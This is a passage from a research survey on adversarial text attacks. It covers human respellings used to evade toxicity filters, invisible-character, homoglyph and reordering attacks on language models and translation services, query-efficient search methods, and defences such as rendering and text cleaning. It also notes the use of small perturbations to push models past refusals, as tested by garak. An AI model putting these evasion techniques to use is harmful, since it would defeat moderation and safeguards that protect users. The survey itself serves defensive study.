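| Respelling as an unknown word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

The model stopped understanding messages with code words well before it stopped flagging them, presumably because the rest of the sentence still revealed the topic. Only two rows, respelling as another known word and spelling by sound, suggest a level at which the model would miss most statements but still recover most of the disguised words. Even there, the gap is small or at the edge of the tested range.

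These are weak estimates of what people would understand, because the same model acted as both moderator and reader, and several of the fitted curves matched the data poorly. People who share a slang also know code words that a model has to infer. Fillies and colleagues expect the threshold to depend on the audience's shared knowledge. Consistent with this, the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes complex word variants in communities that promote eating disorders. A budget that makes a text unreadable to the general public may be realistic for such a group.

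### Spellings collected from real users

Legibility limits how far evaders can alter a word, but most may never reach that limit. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 human-written spellings from 18 million texts, including toxic comments, rumours and search queries. Their system, ANTHRO, groups words by sound using a modified version of Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO also treats lookalikes such as "a" and "@" as the same character and can keep more than one opening letter. Given a word, it returns spellings that share its sound code and lie within a chosen edit distance.

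Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, turned this into a searchable database of more than two million written forms in over 400,000 sound groups. That total includes correctly spelled words as well as disguises. The database keeps growing as new forms are added from social networks.

Neither collection gives a reliable figure for how many characters people typically change. ANTHRO's attack used spellings within one edit of the original word, and CrypText searches within three by default, but these are search limits that exclude more heavily altered spellings. The count also depends on whether a change of case counts as an edit. The spelling "repubLIEcans" is three edits from "republicans" if case counts, but only one if it is ignored. Someone who writes "dirrrty" could add ten more r's without making the word much harder to read, so a spelling with a large edit distance may still be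 easy to decipher.

People's disguises differ from those of attack programs in kind as well as size. People split words with hyphens, repeat letters, spell by sound, and use capitals to bring out a second word, as in "democRATs". Programs more often swap neighbouring letters, imitate wrong-key typos or insert characters that few keyboards offer. The ANTHRO paper lists the disguises that each method produces for offensive words and searches real comments for them. On Reddit, it counts only spellings that at least 50 people had used.

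| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO (collected from people) | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger (typos and lookalikes) | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER (accents and lookalikes) | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an advantage here because its spellings came from similar comments, and VIPER and DeepWordBug each supplied only 31 spellings for the Reddit search. Still, the news comments show that people rarely write what these programs produce. Typing effort may be one reason, and Eger and colleagues expect more visual disguises once unusual characters become easier to type.

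Some people respell words to mock rather than to hide. In a CrypText search of tweets from November 2021, 67% of results for "democrats" were negative, rising to 87% when the search included respellings. Disguises also vary by language. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) derives rules from real Korean examples and groups them by sound, appearance, transliteration, sentence structure and context. A budget based on English letter changes would describe these disguises poorly.

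#### How well the human spellings work

To test detectors on these spellings, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) replaced one important word in each of about 2,000 toxic comments with a human-written variant in *NoisyHate*. They asked paid workers whether the variant could stand in for the original and kept 78.4% of those that passed an attention check. The workers accepted 88.8% of the variants that used capitals to form a second word, but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters. So readers sometimes reject a human-written variant even when it replaces only one word in a comment.

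Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. A detector built on BERT caught only 55.7% of the altered ones. The attacker in this test did not search for the most damaging spelling. Every comment was toxic, so the test did not measure how often the detectors wrongly flag harmless comments.

Published attacks can stop working as services change. In an older study, misspelling an insult lowered a sentence's toxicity score on Perspective from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues tried the same misspelled sentence in 2022, it scored 0.88.

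An attacker who searches for the most damaging human spellings does far more damage than one who respells words at random. In ANTHRO's tests on 200 toxic comments, randomly respelling a quarter of the words lowered what the researchers call Perspective's precision from 0.95 to 0.90, and respelling half lowered it to 0.82. When an automated attack chose the most damaging option from ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings, precision fell to 0.12. TextBugger's machine-made edits explain some of that difference, but choosing the right spelling probably matters more than altering half the words at random.

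A defence designed around human habits can also fail when attackers start using software. A classifier that received only the sounds of words limited the ANTHRO attack's success rate to 2–15%. Once the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, it succeeded 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying.

### What evaders spend

An automated search over spellings needs software and many queries, and real attackers may not bother. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI systems, and found no evidence that anyone outside research uses gradient-based methods like HotFlip.

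They then examined phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. A security company supplied about 9,000 pages from July 2022 that had left its detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at some of the others and found tricks known for decades. This is useful evidence about low-effort evasion, but it could miss sophisticated attacks, because a page that the detector misclassified with high confidence would not have been among the uncertain cases.

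The researchers also describe Facebook's layered spam defences. The first layers block large-scale activity, including attacks that rely on many queries, and the system does not give its verdict immediately. A spammer testing one disguise after another must therefore avoid attracting attention and cope with delayed feedback. Most experiments on text attacks leave out both difficulties, so their query budgets may be too large for a platform like this.

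Attackers spend time as well as queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise. The result suggests that people may be able to save queries by spending more time, although submission times do not show how long each team worked. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

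They conclude that a threat model should include the cost of people's time, and that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having because such attackers are more common. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work to support the claim that there are no known cases of attackers doing so against network-intrusion detectors. Undetected attacks would not appear among known cases, though, and language models may now be making skilled labour much cheaper for attackers.

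#### Trying again on Roblox

Evaders on the gaming platform Roblox seem to rely on persistence. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million chat messages from 105,214 users in four games. Roblox had masked part of about 4% of the messages with "#" signs. The researchers then followed 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before, reading 12,612 messages to see what those users did next.

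Many of these users changed their wording and tried again. They used alternative spellings and code words, replaced letters with numbers, split messages over several lines, and tested what the filter would allow. Each attempt is in effect a query, and the masking shows users which part to change, so an ordinary chat window provides enough feedback for a simple search.

The usual budget, which limits the number of edits per message, does not cover splitting a message. If a filter blocks a sentence but allows each half of it, a user can send the halves separately without changing a letter. A tester who allows ten edits per message would still miss this attack. Kaushik and colleagues found that the filter they studied often caught isolated explicit terms but missed harmful meaning that built up over a conversation.

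The study cannot show how common each method is, because the researchers selected users whom the filter had already caught and stopped collecting data when no new methods appeared. It may also undercount small respellings. The researchers extracted the text from screen recordings and, to avoid counting a line twice, removed messages more than 85% similar to another. A 20-letter message and a retry with one changed letter are about 95% similar, so this step could have removed one of them.

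### Can a defender identify the attacker from the text?

A platform that could infer a sender's resources from an altered message could choose its tests and defences accordingly. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) tried to infer three properties of an attack from the text it produced. They ran 11 attack programs against abuse and sentiment detectors, then trained simple classifiers on the results. Some classifiers used BERT's numerical summary of the text, and others used the internal activity of the model under attack.

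Guessing would be right half the time on each question. On datasets like those used in training, average accuracy was

- 74% on whether the attack had white-box or black-box access
- 75% on whether it changed whole words or characters
- 78% on whether it used linguistic constraints, which are rules meant to keep the altered sentence coherent

Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar datasets. Classifiers that used BERT's summary averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the pair of datasets, and those that used the target model's activity averaged between 50% and 55%. The classifiers that used the target model's activity had done better on familiar data, so their advantage there apparently came from details of each dataset rather than general signs of an attack.

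The result for access is also less informative than it looks, because only two of the 11 programs, HotFlip and TextBugger, counted as white-box, and both change characters. A classifier could score well by recognising the edits typical of those two programs without learning anything general about access.

Finding the altered words worked better across datasets. The BERT-based method scored 0.74 on familiar data and 0.69 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. Xie and colleagues note that altered words tend to be rare in ordinary text, which may help explain why they stand out.

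All of these texts came from the attack libraries OpenAttack and TextAttack. The classifiers might help a platform spot someone running downloaded attack software, but they haven't been tested on users who type their own disguises. The 11 programs included TextBugger, VIPER and DeepWordBug, which produce spellings that ANTHRO's designers seldom found in news comments.

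## Invisible and lookalike characters: budgets of zero to five

Computers store text as codes, nearly always from the Unicode standard, and software turns the codes into shapes on a screen. Different codes can produce the same shapes, but a language model receives the codes. An attacker can therefore change the model's input without changing what readers see, and doesn't have to worry about keeping the text readable, as someone respelling an insult does. Boucher and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on five language tasks and eight models, allowing zero to five changes per text. They got Google Translate to turn "paypal" into "father" with one Cyrillic letter.

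### Four changes that readers cannot see

The attacker can insert invisible characters, such as those that mark where a line may break, or replace letters with lookalikes, called homoglyphs. The attacker can also add a letter followed by a backspace, so that neither appears on the screen. Unicode also has control characters for mixing text that runs in opposite directions, such as English and Arabic, and an attacker can use them to store letters in one order and display them in another.

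One unit of budget means a different amount of change for each method. The last two columns count ordinary character edits.

| Method | One unit of budget | Edits per unit | Edits at a budget of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | One inserted character | 1 | 5 |
| Homoglyphs | One replaced letter | 1 | 5 |
| Deletions | One added letter and a backspace | 2 | 10 |
| Reorderings | Two neighbouring characters swapped, plus ten control characters | 11 | 55 |

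A reordering attacker with a budget of five therefore makes eleven times as many edits as a homoglyph attacker with the same budget. Readers wouldn't notice either kind of edit, but a program that counts unusual characters would find the reorderings much more easily.

Like a misspelling, an invisible character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, and a homoglyph can turn a common word into one that appears rarely or never in the model's training data. Reorderings also give the model letters in the wrong order, and deletions give it letters that no reader sees.

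### A search of about 350 queries

Boucher and colleagues searched for damaging changes with differential evolution, a method that keeps a group of candidate solutions and improves them by combining them. Here a candidate is a list of numbers that determines where each change goes and what it is. The search starts with 32 random candidates. To improve one of them, the program picks three candidates a, b and c at random and calculates

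a + F × (b − c)

where F is a setting between 0 and 2. If a, b and c place a change at positions 12, 30 and 20, and F is 0.5, the formula gives position 17. The program mixes numbers calculated this way with numbers from the old candidate, tries the resulting text on the target model, and keeps whichever version does more damage. It does this for all 32 candidates in each round and stops after at most ten rounds.

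That comes to 32 + 10 × 32 = 352 queries per text. The attacker needs only the model's outputs. In translation, for example, the program measures damage by the edit distance between the new translation and the original one, so it needs no confidence scores.

The researchers did not limit queries, but they capped the search because it usually stopped improving early on. They say a larger search would probably find more damaging changes, so their results are a lower bound on what an attacker could do. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes each plotted result as the best from a single run of a "resource-constrained optimization", averaged over all the texts.

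The search probably misses more when the budget is larger. A 50-character text has 51 places for an invisible character, and the researchers used three such characters, so there are 153 ways to make one change. In principle, 352 queries are enough to try them all. Five changes allow about 745 million combinations, and the search tries fewer than one in a million of them. The results for a budget of five may therefore understate the possible damage by more than the results for a budget of one.

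Finding the changes took an average of 432 seconds per sentence for translation, 51 seconds for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 18 seconds for detecting toxic comments. The number of queries was similar in each case, so the difference presumably comes mostly from how long each model takes to process a query. Testing one method at one budget on 500 translation sentences therefore took the researchers about 60 hours, but an attacker who wants to disguise one such sentence needs about seven minutes.

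### What happened as the budget rose

The researchers give one sentence, "And I think about my father", at every budget, and the table shows what its French translation means. BLEU measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match a reference translation, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Invisible characters | BLEU | Meaning of the French translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
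| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it is the end of the road for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's |
| 4 | 1.9 | Mostly the word "parent", over and over |
| 5 | 0.9 | Mostly the word "and", over and over |

The single character in the second row splits "about" and leaves "bout", which is French for "end". In the third row, a character splits "father" into "fat" and "her". These errors produce fluent sentences, so someone who reads only the French might not suspect anything. The nonsense produced at higher budgets does more damage by the researchers' measure but would be much easier to notice.

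Over 500 sentences, translations became steadily worse as the budget rose, with edit distance growing roughly linearly. Reorderings produced the largest distances. The next table gives the best result from any of the four methods on the other open models, with a budget of up to five.

| Task | Model | Result | Did invisible characters work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier | Performance fell by up to 75% | No |
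| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | Attacker got the chosen label 80.0% of the time | Yes |
| Labelling names of people, places and so on | BERT | Attacker got the chosen label 90.2% of the time | No |
| Identifying emotions | DistilBERT | Attacker got the chosen label 79.2% of the time | No |

The success rates for chosen labels look higher than they should. In the RoBERTa test, the attacker aimed for each of the three labels in turn, including the one the model already gave, so changing nothing would succeed about 33% of the time. If the attacker always succeeded on that third of the attempts, an overall rate of 80% means success on about 70% of the attempts that required a different answer. For names, the researchers counted a success if the model gave the chosen label to even one part of the text.

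When the attacker could see only RoBERTa's labels, the success rate at a budget of five was 79.6%, almost the same as when it could also see confidence scores. At lower budgets, the label-only attacker did slightly worse than the one with scores. Without scores to guide it, the search has to find a working change by luck. Since this usually happened within about 350 queries, working changes must be fairly common when the attacker can make five. A large perturbation budget can apparently make up for limited access to the model.

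Invisible characters had no effect on three of the five open models at any budget. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on such characters or, more likely, that their tokenizers discard the ones used in the tests. A tester who tried only invisible characters would have concluded that IBM's detector was robust, although the other three methods worked well against it.

Boucher and colleagues conclude that one invisible change can seriously harm a vulnerable model and that three can make most models useless. But each invisible change is not especially powerful by itself. On the task of comparing sentences, the four methods needed a budget of ten to do about as well as five older attacks that make visible changes, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. The advantage of invisible changes is that an attacker can add more of them without the reader noticing.

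The same search can also look for texts that take a model a long time to process. Reorderings slowed the Facebook translation model the most. This may be partly because each reordering lengthens the input by ten control characters.

### Paid services and the researchers' own budget

The researchers also attacked three commercial services. They used the full search on Google's toxicity detector, Perspective, but tested only 50 comments. For Google Translate and Microsoft's translation service, they reduced the experiment to 20 sentences and at most three rounds of search because of the cost.

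With 32 candidates, three rounds take 128 queries per text. Testing 20 sentences with four methods and budgets from one to five then takes about 51,000 queries per service. The full version, with 500 sentences and ten rounds, would have taken about 3.5 million. The researchers simulated a weaker attacker mainly because they had to pay for queries across many texts and settings. A real attacker with one message could far more easily pay for the 352 queries that ten rounds take, or for several thousand.

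An attacker may not need to query the intended target. Texts that the researchers altered to mislead Google's service also worsened Microsoft's translations, and vice versa. An attacker could therefore search for effective alterations on a service with cheap queries, then send only the finished text to the target.

### Turning the text into a picture and reading it back

To process text as a reader sees it, a defender can render the text as an image, read the image with optical character recognition, and pass the result to the model. Invisible characters, deleted letters and control characters do not appear in the image, so they never reach the model.

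Boucher and colleagues tried this on the sentences they had altered to mislead Facebook's translation model. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the BLEU score on untouched text by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misreads ordinary letters.

The homoglyph result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers did not run a new search against the defended system. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for homoglyphs that the recognition software misreads. For the other three methods, a new search should make little difference as long as the defence renders the text correctly.

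Defenders can counter these three methods with fewer resources. A program can remove invisible characters, put reordered letters in their displayed order, and apply or reject deletions. Homoglyphs are harder to counter because the defender needs a list of which characters look alike, and Unicode is very large.

*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can get past the picture defence by adding small visible marks, such as accents, to letters. The attacks again used 32 candidates, ten rounds and budgets of up to five. The table gives each model's score out of 100, although the tasks use different measures.

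| System | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model behind character recognition | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| IBM's toxicity detector behind character recognition | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| Translation model that works directly from pictures | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question-answering model that takes in individual characters | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to bring the protected toxicity detector below 50% accuracy. The researchers asked 200 people to judge 12 altered sentences. On the six that the detector got wrong, between 94% and 99% of people answered correctly. However, the researchers had chosen short sentences with fairly mild insults, and longer texts might be harder to read.

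The picture defence therefore makes the attacker's changes visible again. A budget of five characters limits how strange a text looks when the attacker adds accents, but not when the attacker adds invisible characters.

### What limits an attacker whose changes are invisible?

A budget on invisible changes reflects neither how much change readers will tolerate, since they can't see it, nor the attacker's effort, since a program can insert a thousand invisible characters as easily as five. Boucher and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could raise the budget arbitrarily without changing how the text looks. Reordering alone can produce more than 500 trillion ways to store a 50-character text that all look the same. For this reason, *Fall of Giants* (2021), which describes invisible-character attacks on commercial text services, drops the usual measure of how much a text has changed.

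Budgets of zero to five are still useful in experiments. They show how quickly a model fails and let researchers compare models under the same search. But a model that withstands five changes may fail against an attacker who can make fifty.

The attacker's limits mostly have little to do with the number of changes. Invisibility depends on the software that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports tests of 235 Unicode control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Only 130 stayed invisible in all three, and some of those may show up in other programs. An attacker who does not know what software readers use may have to choose from fewer characters.

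The attacker also has to get the altered codes to the model. Most programs do not copy deleted letters to the clipboard, so a deletion attack usually fails if the victim copies and pastes the text, and the attacker has to submit the codes directly.

In other cases, the attacker needs control over a source. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) used these methods to hide evidence from automatic fact-checkers. They found that the attacker has to replace the original evidence, not just add an altered copy beside it. On a closely watched website, getting permission to edit a page could be much harder than adding a sixth invisible character. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore list the attacker's ability to modify sources separately from knowledge of the fact-checker and access to other models.

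Boucher describes an attack on search engines in which someone builds several websites promoting an unproven drug and puts the same invisible change into the drug's name on each of them. The attacker then posts the altered name on social media. Anyone who copies it into a search engine may get only the attacker's pages, because no others contain that exact series of codes. The attacker needs only one change and barely has to search for it, because almost any will work. Most of the effort goes into building the websites and finding an audience.

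### Changing most of the text

If invisible changes carry no penalty, an attacker can skip the search and alter the whole text. Later studies tested this by changing a share of the characters instead of a fixed number.

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) applied the four methods to 300 pieces of code. They asked OpenAI models whether each piece matched its description, and the right answer was always yes. The changes started at the beginning of the code and covered 20% to 100% of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and for GPT-4o from May 2024. Both models answered every question correctly before the changes.

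| Budget | GPT-3.5, reorderings | GPT-3.5, invisible characters | GPT-3.5, deletions | GPT-3.5, homoglyphs | GPT-4o, all four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.7 | 65.7 | 60.3 | 86.7 | 0.7–1.3 |
| 60% | 47.3 | 50.7 | 27.3 | 63.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| 100% | 16.3 | 47.7 | 15.3 | 67.7 | 0–2.3 |

Homoglyphs seem the least harmful, but their percentages refer only to characters that have a suitable lookalike, so a homoglyph budget of 100% can leave much of the code unchanged. Reordering also differs between the studies, since Wen and colleagues reversed one long block of code, while Boucher's group swapped neighbouring characters in the earlier experiments.

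GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time, whatever the method or budget. Wen and colleagues think it may have had a safeguard that detects strange characters and rejects the code, but they concede that their test cannot identify the reason. A model that could not read the code might also have answered "No". Asking GPT-4o to explain the code might have helped distinguish the two explanations. The lowest budget was also high, at 20% of characters, or 100 in a 500-character program. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply somewhere between zero and that level, so the experiment cannot show whether five changes would have been enough.

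#### Models that can read through the noise

Some newer models cope with far more than five invisible characters. To stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one in school mathematics problems, as described in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. At three per visible character, a 200-character problem gains 600 invisible characters, 120 times the largest budget in most of the original experiments.

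| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 70.6% |

Both models reason through a problem before answering. Llama models, by contrast, could hardly handle the altered text. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones.

Accuracy depended on the variety of the inserted characters and the length of the text, as well as the number of insertions. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when all the inserted characters were the same, but only 2.2% when the researchers drew them at random from 256 kinds. With one invisible character after each visible one, adding a long, irrelevant introduction lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%, although the proportion of invisible characters stayed the same.

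A defender can recover some of the lost accuracy by telling the model to remove the noise. When Zhuo and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B, its accuracy on text with one invisible character after each visible one rose from 57.5% to 72.8%. The instruction hardly helped when two or three invisible characters followed each visible one.

These results measure how well the models handle characters placed in a regular pattern, without a search for the most damaging positions. An attacker who placed a few characters carefully might do more damage than the results suggest, but a model that can handle hundreds of them might also handle five.

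#### Counting pieces instead of characters

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) suggests a better predictor of damage than the number of edits. The study tested Laya, a smaller open model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options, and could be used to sort customers' messages. A version that the researchers had trained further got 87.1% of unaltered texts right. They applied 16 kinds of character change to the texts, and the table shows how many of those right answers the model lost under eight of these changes.

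| Change | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Invisible space after every character | 72% |
| Wide versions of letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic lookalikes for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Invisible characters after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Accents | 12.4% |
| Greek lookalikes at a rate of 30% | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic lookalikes at a rate of 10% | 5.7% |
| A control character that reverses reading direction | 2.6% |

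The model lost 54% of its right answers under one change and 11.8% under another, both at a nominal rate of 30%, so the rate alone is a poor guide to the damage. Khan and P found that the loss closely followed the growth in the number of tokens, the pieces into which the model splits its input. The rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean that ranking the changes by token growth or by damage gives exactly the same order.

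A tester could therefore set a budget in extra tokens. This would probably reflect the damage to a model like Laya better than a character count, but it would not measure the attacker's effort any better. The budget would also depend on the model, because models split text differently. The study used artificial texts labeled by another AI model, and every version of Laya had the same underlying design, so the correlation may be weaker for other texts and models.

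Cleaning the text worked better than training the model on noisy examples. Khan and P designed one cleaning program for only a few kinds of attack. On 12 character tricks outside that design, it reduced the share of correct answers lost from 34.9% to 23.7%. A more thorough program reduced the loss to 1.5%, although its designers knew which tricks would be in the test. Neither program lowered accuracy on clean text. Training on random character noise reduced the loss from the same tricks by only 3.7 percentage points.

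A defender who removes or converts all the relevant characters may not need to worry about how many the attacker inserts. But if the cleaning program misses one kind, the attacker can use as many of that kind as the text has room for.

#### When more homoglyphs stop helping

After a certain point, adding more homoglyphs can also have little effect. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test on a RoBERTa-based detector of AI-written text that caught every unaltered sample.

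| Replacement rate | Average letters replaced | Samples that evaded the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% |

Increasing the number of replacements from 45 to 89 gained the attacker only one percentage point. The experiment varied the replacement rate, not the effort spent on choosing letters. Searching for the best letters to replace might evade the detector with fewer replacements, as it did in other attacks, and might also succeed on some of the remaining 59% of samples.

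Chatbots can often recover the original characters behind homoglyphs from context. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a well-known mathematics question even when nearly all its characters had been replaced and people struggled to read it. The question had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so they could fill in the original wording.

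The researchers then exploited this tendency by changing a number in a familiar problem and writing the new number with a homoglyph that the chatbot did not recognise. For example, in a standard puzzle that starts with an eight-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A student would solve the puzzle for six gallons, but the chatbot used the usual eight.

On 69 homework questions, the attack needed an average of about three changed characters and fewer than two attempts for each chatbot. Often one character was enough, and extra changes could weaken the attack. When the researchers replaced one number in a series with a lookalike, ChatGPT solved the wrong problem. When they replaced four numbers with the same lookalike, it read the character as π, factored it out and found the right pattern.

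The small number of edits doesn't reflect most of the work, which included rewording questions, finding a lookalike that the chatbot could not identify, and choosing a number that mattered. The minimum number of changed characters was zero, so at least one question apparently defeated a chatbot without any lookalike. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the homoglyphs from that of the rewording.

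### One change by default

Existing software now automates much of this work for attackers and testers. TextAttack includes the original attack with its differential evolution search. garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for security weaknesses, uses all four methods to test whether small changes can make a model answer harmful requests it should refuse. Its default budget is one change per prompt.

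The tool tries many possible changes instead of using an evolutionary search, but its default settings limit it to 24 positions. A long prompt has many more places for an invisible character, so even at a budget of one the test may miss a change that works, and a model that passes has resisted only a limited set of single changes. To test against an attacker who can add invisible characters freely, a tester would need to raise the budget and include texts with changes throughout.

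Hidden instructions need a separate test. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) examines how five leading models respond to messages written entirely in invisible characters. The number of characters depends mainly on the message's length and encoding.

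## Attackers with few queries

An attacker who adds invisible characters has little reason to limit how many, but still has to find out which texts the target model misreads. That usually takes queries, which real services restrict. *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul, 2021) describes services that allow a fixed number of queries and then charge for each extra one. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a service can also block someone who sends too many queries in a short time, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds that a stream of similar texts may expose the attacker.

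In most of the studies below, the attacker replaces words with synonyms instead of changing characters, and the researchers report the share of words changed. The results apply only partly to misspellings, because a word has far more misspellings than synonyms. TextHacker considers four substitutes for each word, while the spelling rules of Jones and colleagues allow 389 misspellings of "miserable".

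### What a query budget costs in money

Yu and colleagues attacked Amazon's paid sentiment-analysis service with up to 2,000 queries per text. Because of the cost, they tested only 20 film reviews. Their attack succeeded on 75% of the reviews and two earlier attacks each succeeded on 65%, a difference of two reviews.

Prices vary, but suppose a service charges one dollar per thousand queries. Running three attacks on 20 reviews, with up to 2,000 queries per attack on each review, could then cost the researchers $120. The same test on 1,000 reviews, a common number in this field, could cost $6,000. But an attacker with one review to disguise would pay at most two dollars, or five cents with a budget of 50 queries.

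As in the tests of paid translation services, money limits researchers much more than attackers. Cost would matter to an attacker disguising thousands of different texts or using an inefficient search method. One method described below averaged 62,346 queries per successful attack, or about $62 at the same price. For other attackers, the risk of being blocked is probably a better reason to save queries.

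### How search methods spend their queries

Suppose the attacker can see confidence scores and has ten possible substitutes for each word of a 20-word review. If the attacker may replace any number of words, there are

(10 + 1)^20 − 1

altered reviews, or about 670 billion billion. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared several ways of searching through such a collection.

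The methods that need the fewest queries rank the words by importance. A typical one deletes each word in turn and checks how far the model's confidence falls. This takes one query per word, so a 20-word text requires 20 queries before the attacker tries any substitute. The attacker then goes through the words in order of importance, tries all ten substitutes for each, and keeps the best. If three changes are enough, the whole attack takes 50 queries.

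Instead of ranking the words first, a greedy search tries every substitute at every unchanged position before each change, so three changes take 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 queries. A beam search that follows eight versions of the review at once could take 3,160. The difference between ranking and greedy search grows with the length of the review. For a 200-word review, three changes take 230 queries with ranking and 5,970 with greedy search, and a longer review may also need more changes.

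Yoo and colleagues ran these methods without a query limit. The table shows their results against BERT with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Short film reviews | Longer Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 48.8%, 49 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Words ranked by deleting each one | 53.6%, 59 | 91.9%, 364 |
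| Greedy search | 78.6%, 214 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam search, eight versions | 81.2%, 632 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0%, 1,670 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4%, 2,039 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm each keep 60 versions of a text and combine the better ones. Broader searches mostly succeed more often, but the gains from extra queries shrink. Across nearly all the tests, the particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as the widest beam search, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm usually did worse than the beam search despite using more queries.

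Ranking works well on the Yelp reviews, where it comes close to greedy search with a tenth of the queries. On short film reviews it falls 25 points behind. In some tests on pairs of short sentences, ranking did not save queries. When the rules left few acceptable synonyms, greedy search needed an average of seven queries and ranking needed 22, because ranking the words took more queries than trying all the substitutes.

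When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries, ranking did well at low budgets on both kinds of review, but greedy and beam search overtook it at higher budgets. At the lowest budgets, choosing words at random did better than ranking them by deletion, because the random attacker could start trying substitutes immediately. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on both the query budget and the target model.

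The broader searches also changed fewer words. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, the widest beam search replaced 2.4% of words, while ranking by deletion replaced 5.1%. A limit on changed words would therefore favour the attacker who can make more queries, as it did with the spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments.

Yoo and colleagues also warn that many earlier papers introduced a new search method together with new rules about which substitutes to allow. A higher success rate there may come from looser rules rather than a better search.

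### Getting by with fewer queries

Later researchers tried to get the benefits of a broad search with fewer queries. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) did part of the word ranking without querying the target, using a separate model trained on different data to estimate which words matter. They also grouped altered texts with similar meanings and sent only one from each group, assuming the target would respond to the others in much the same way.

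The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues used 75% fewer queries on average than four earlier attacks, and lowered the success rate by less than 2%. On long film reviews, it needed 563 queries, compared with 1,584 for a well-known ranking method. When they replaced their ranking with a random order, the attack used slightly fewer queries (508) but changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%.

*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) saves queries by recording how much each substitute lowered the model's confidence on earlier texts, then using a statistical test to skip substitutes with weak records. This cut queries by 32.6% on average. An attacker with a single text gains little from such a record, so the method suits repeated attacks on the same service.

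All of these attacks need confidence scores. An attacker who sees only labels usually learns nothing from deleting one word, because the label stays the same. Label-only attacks therefore tend to replace words at random until the label changes, then use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original.

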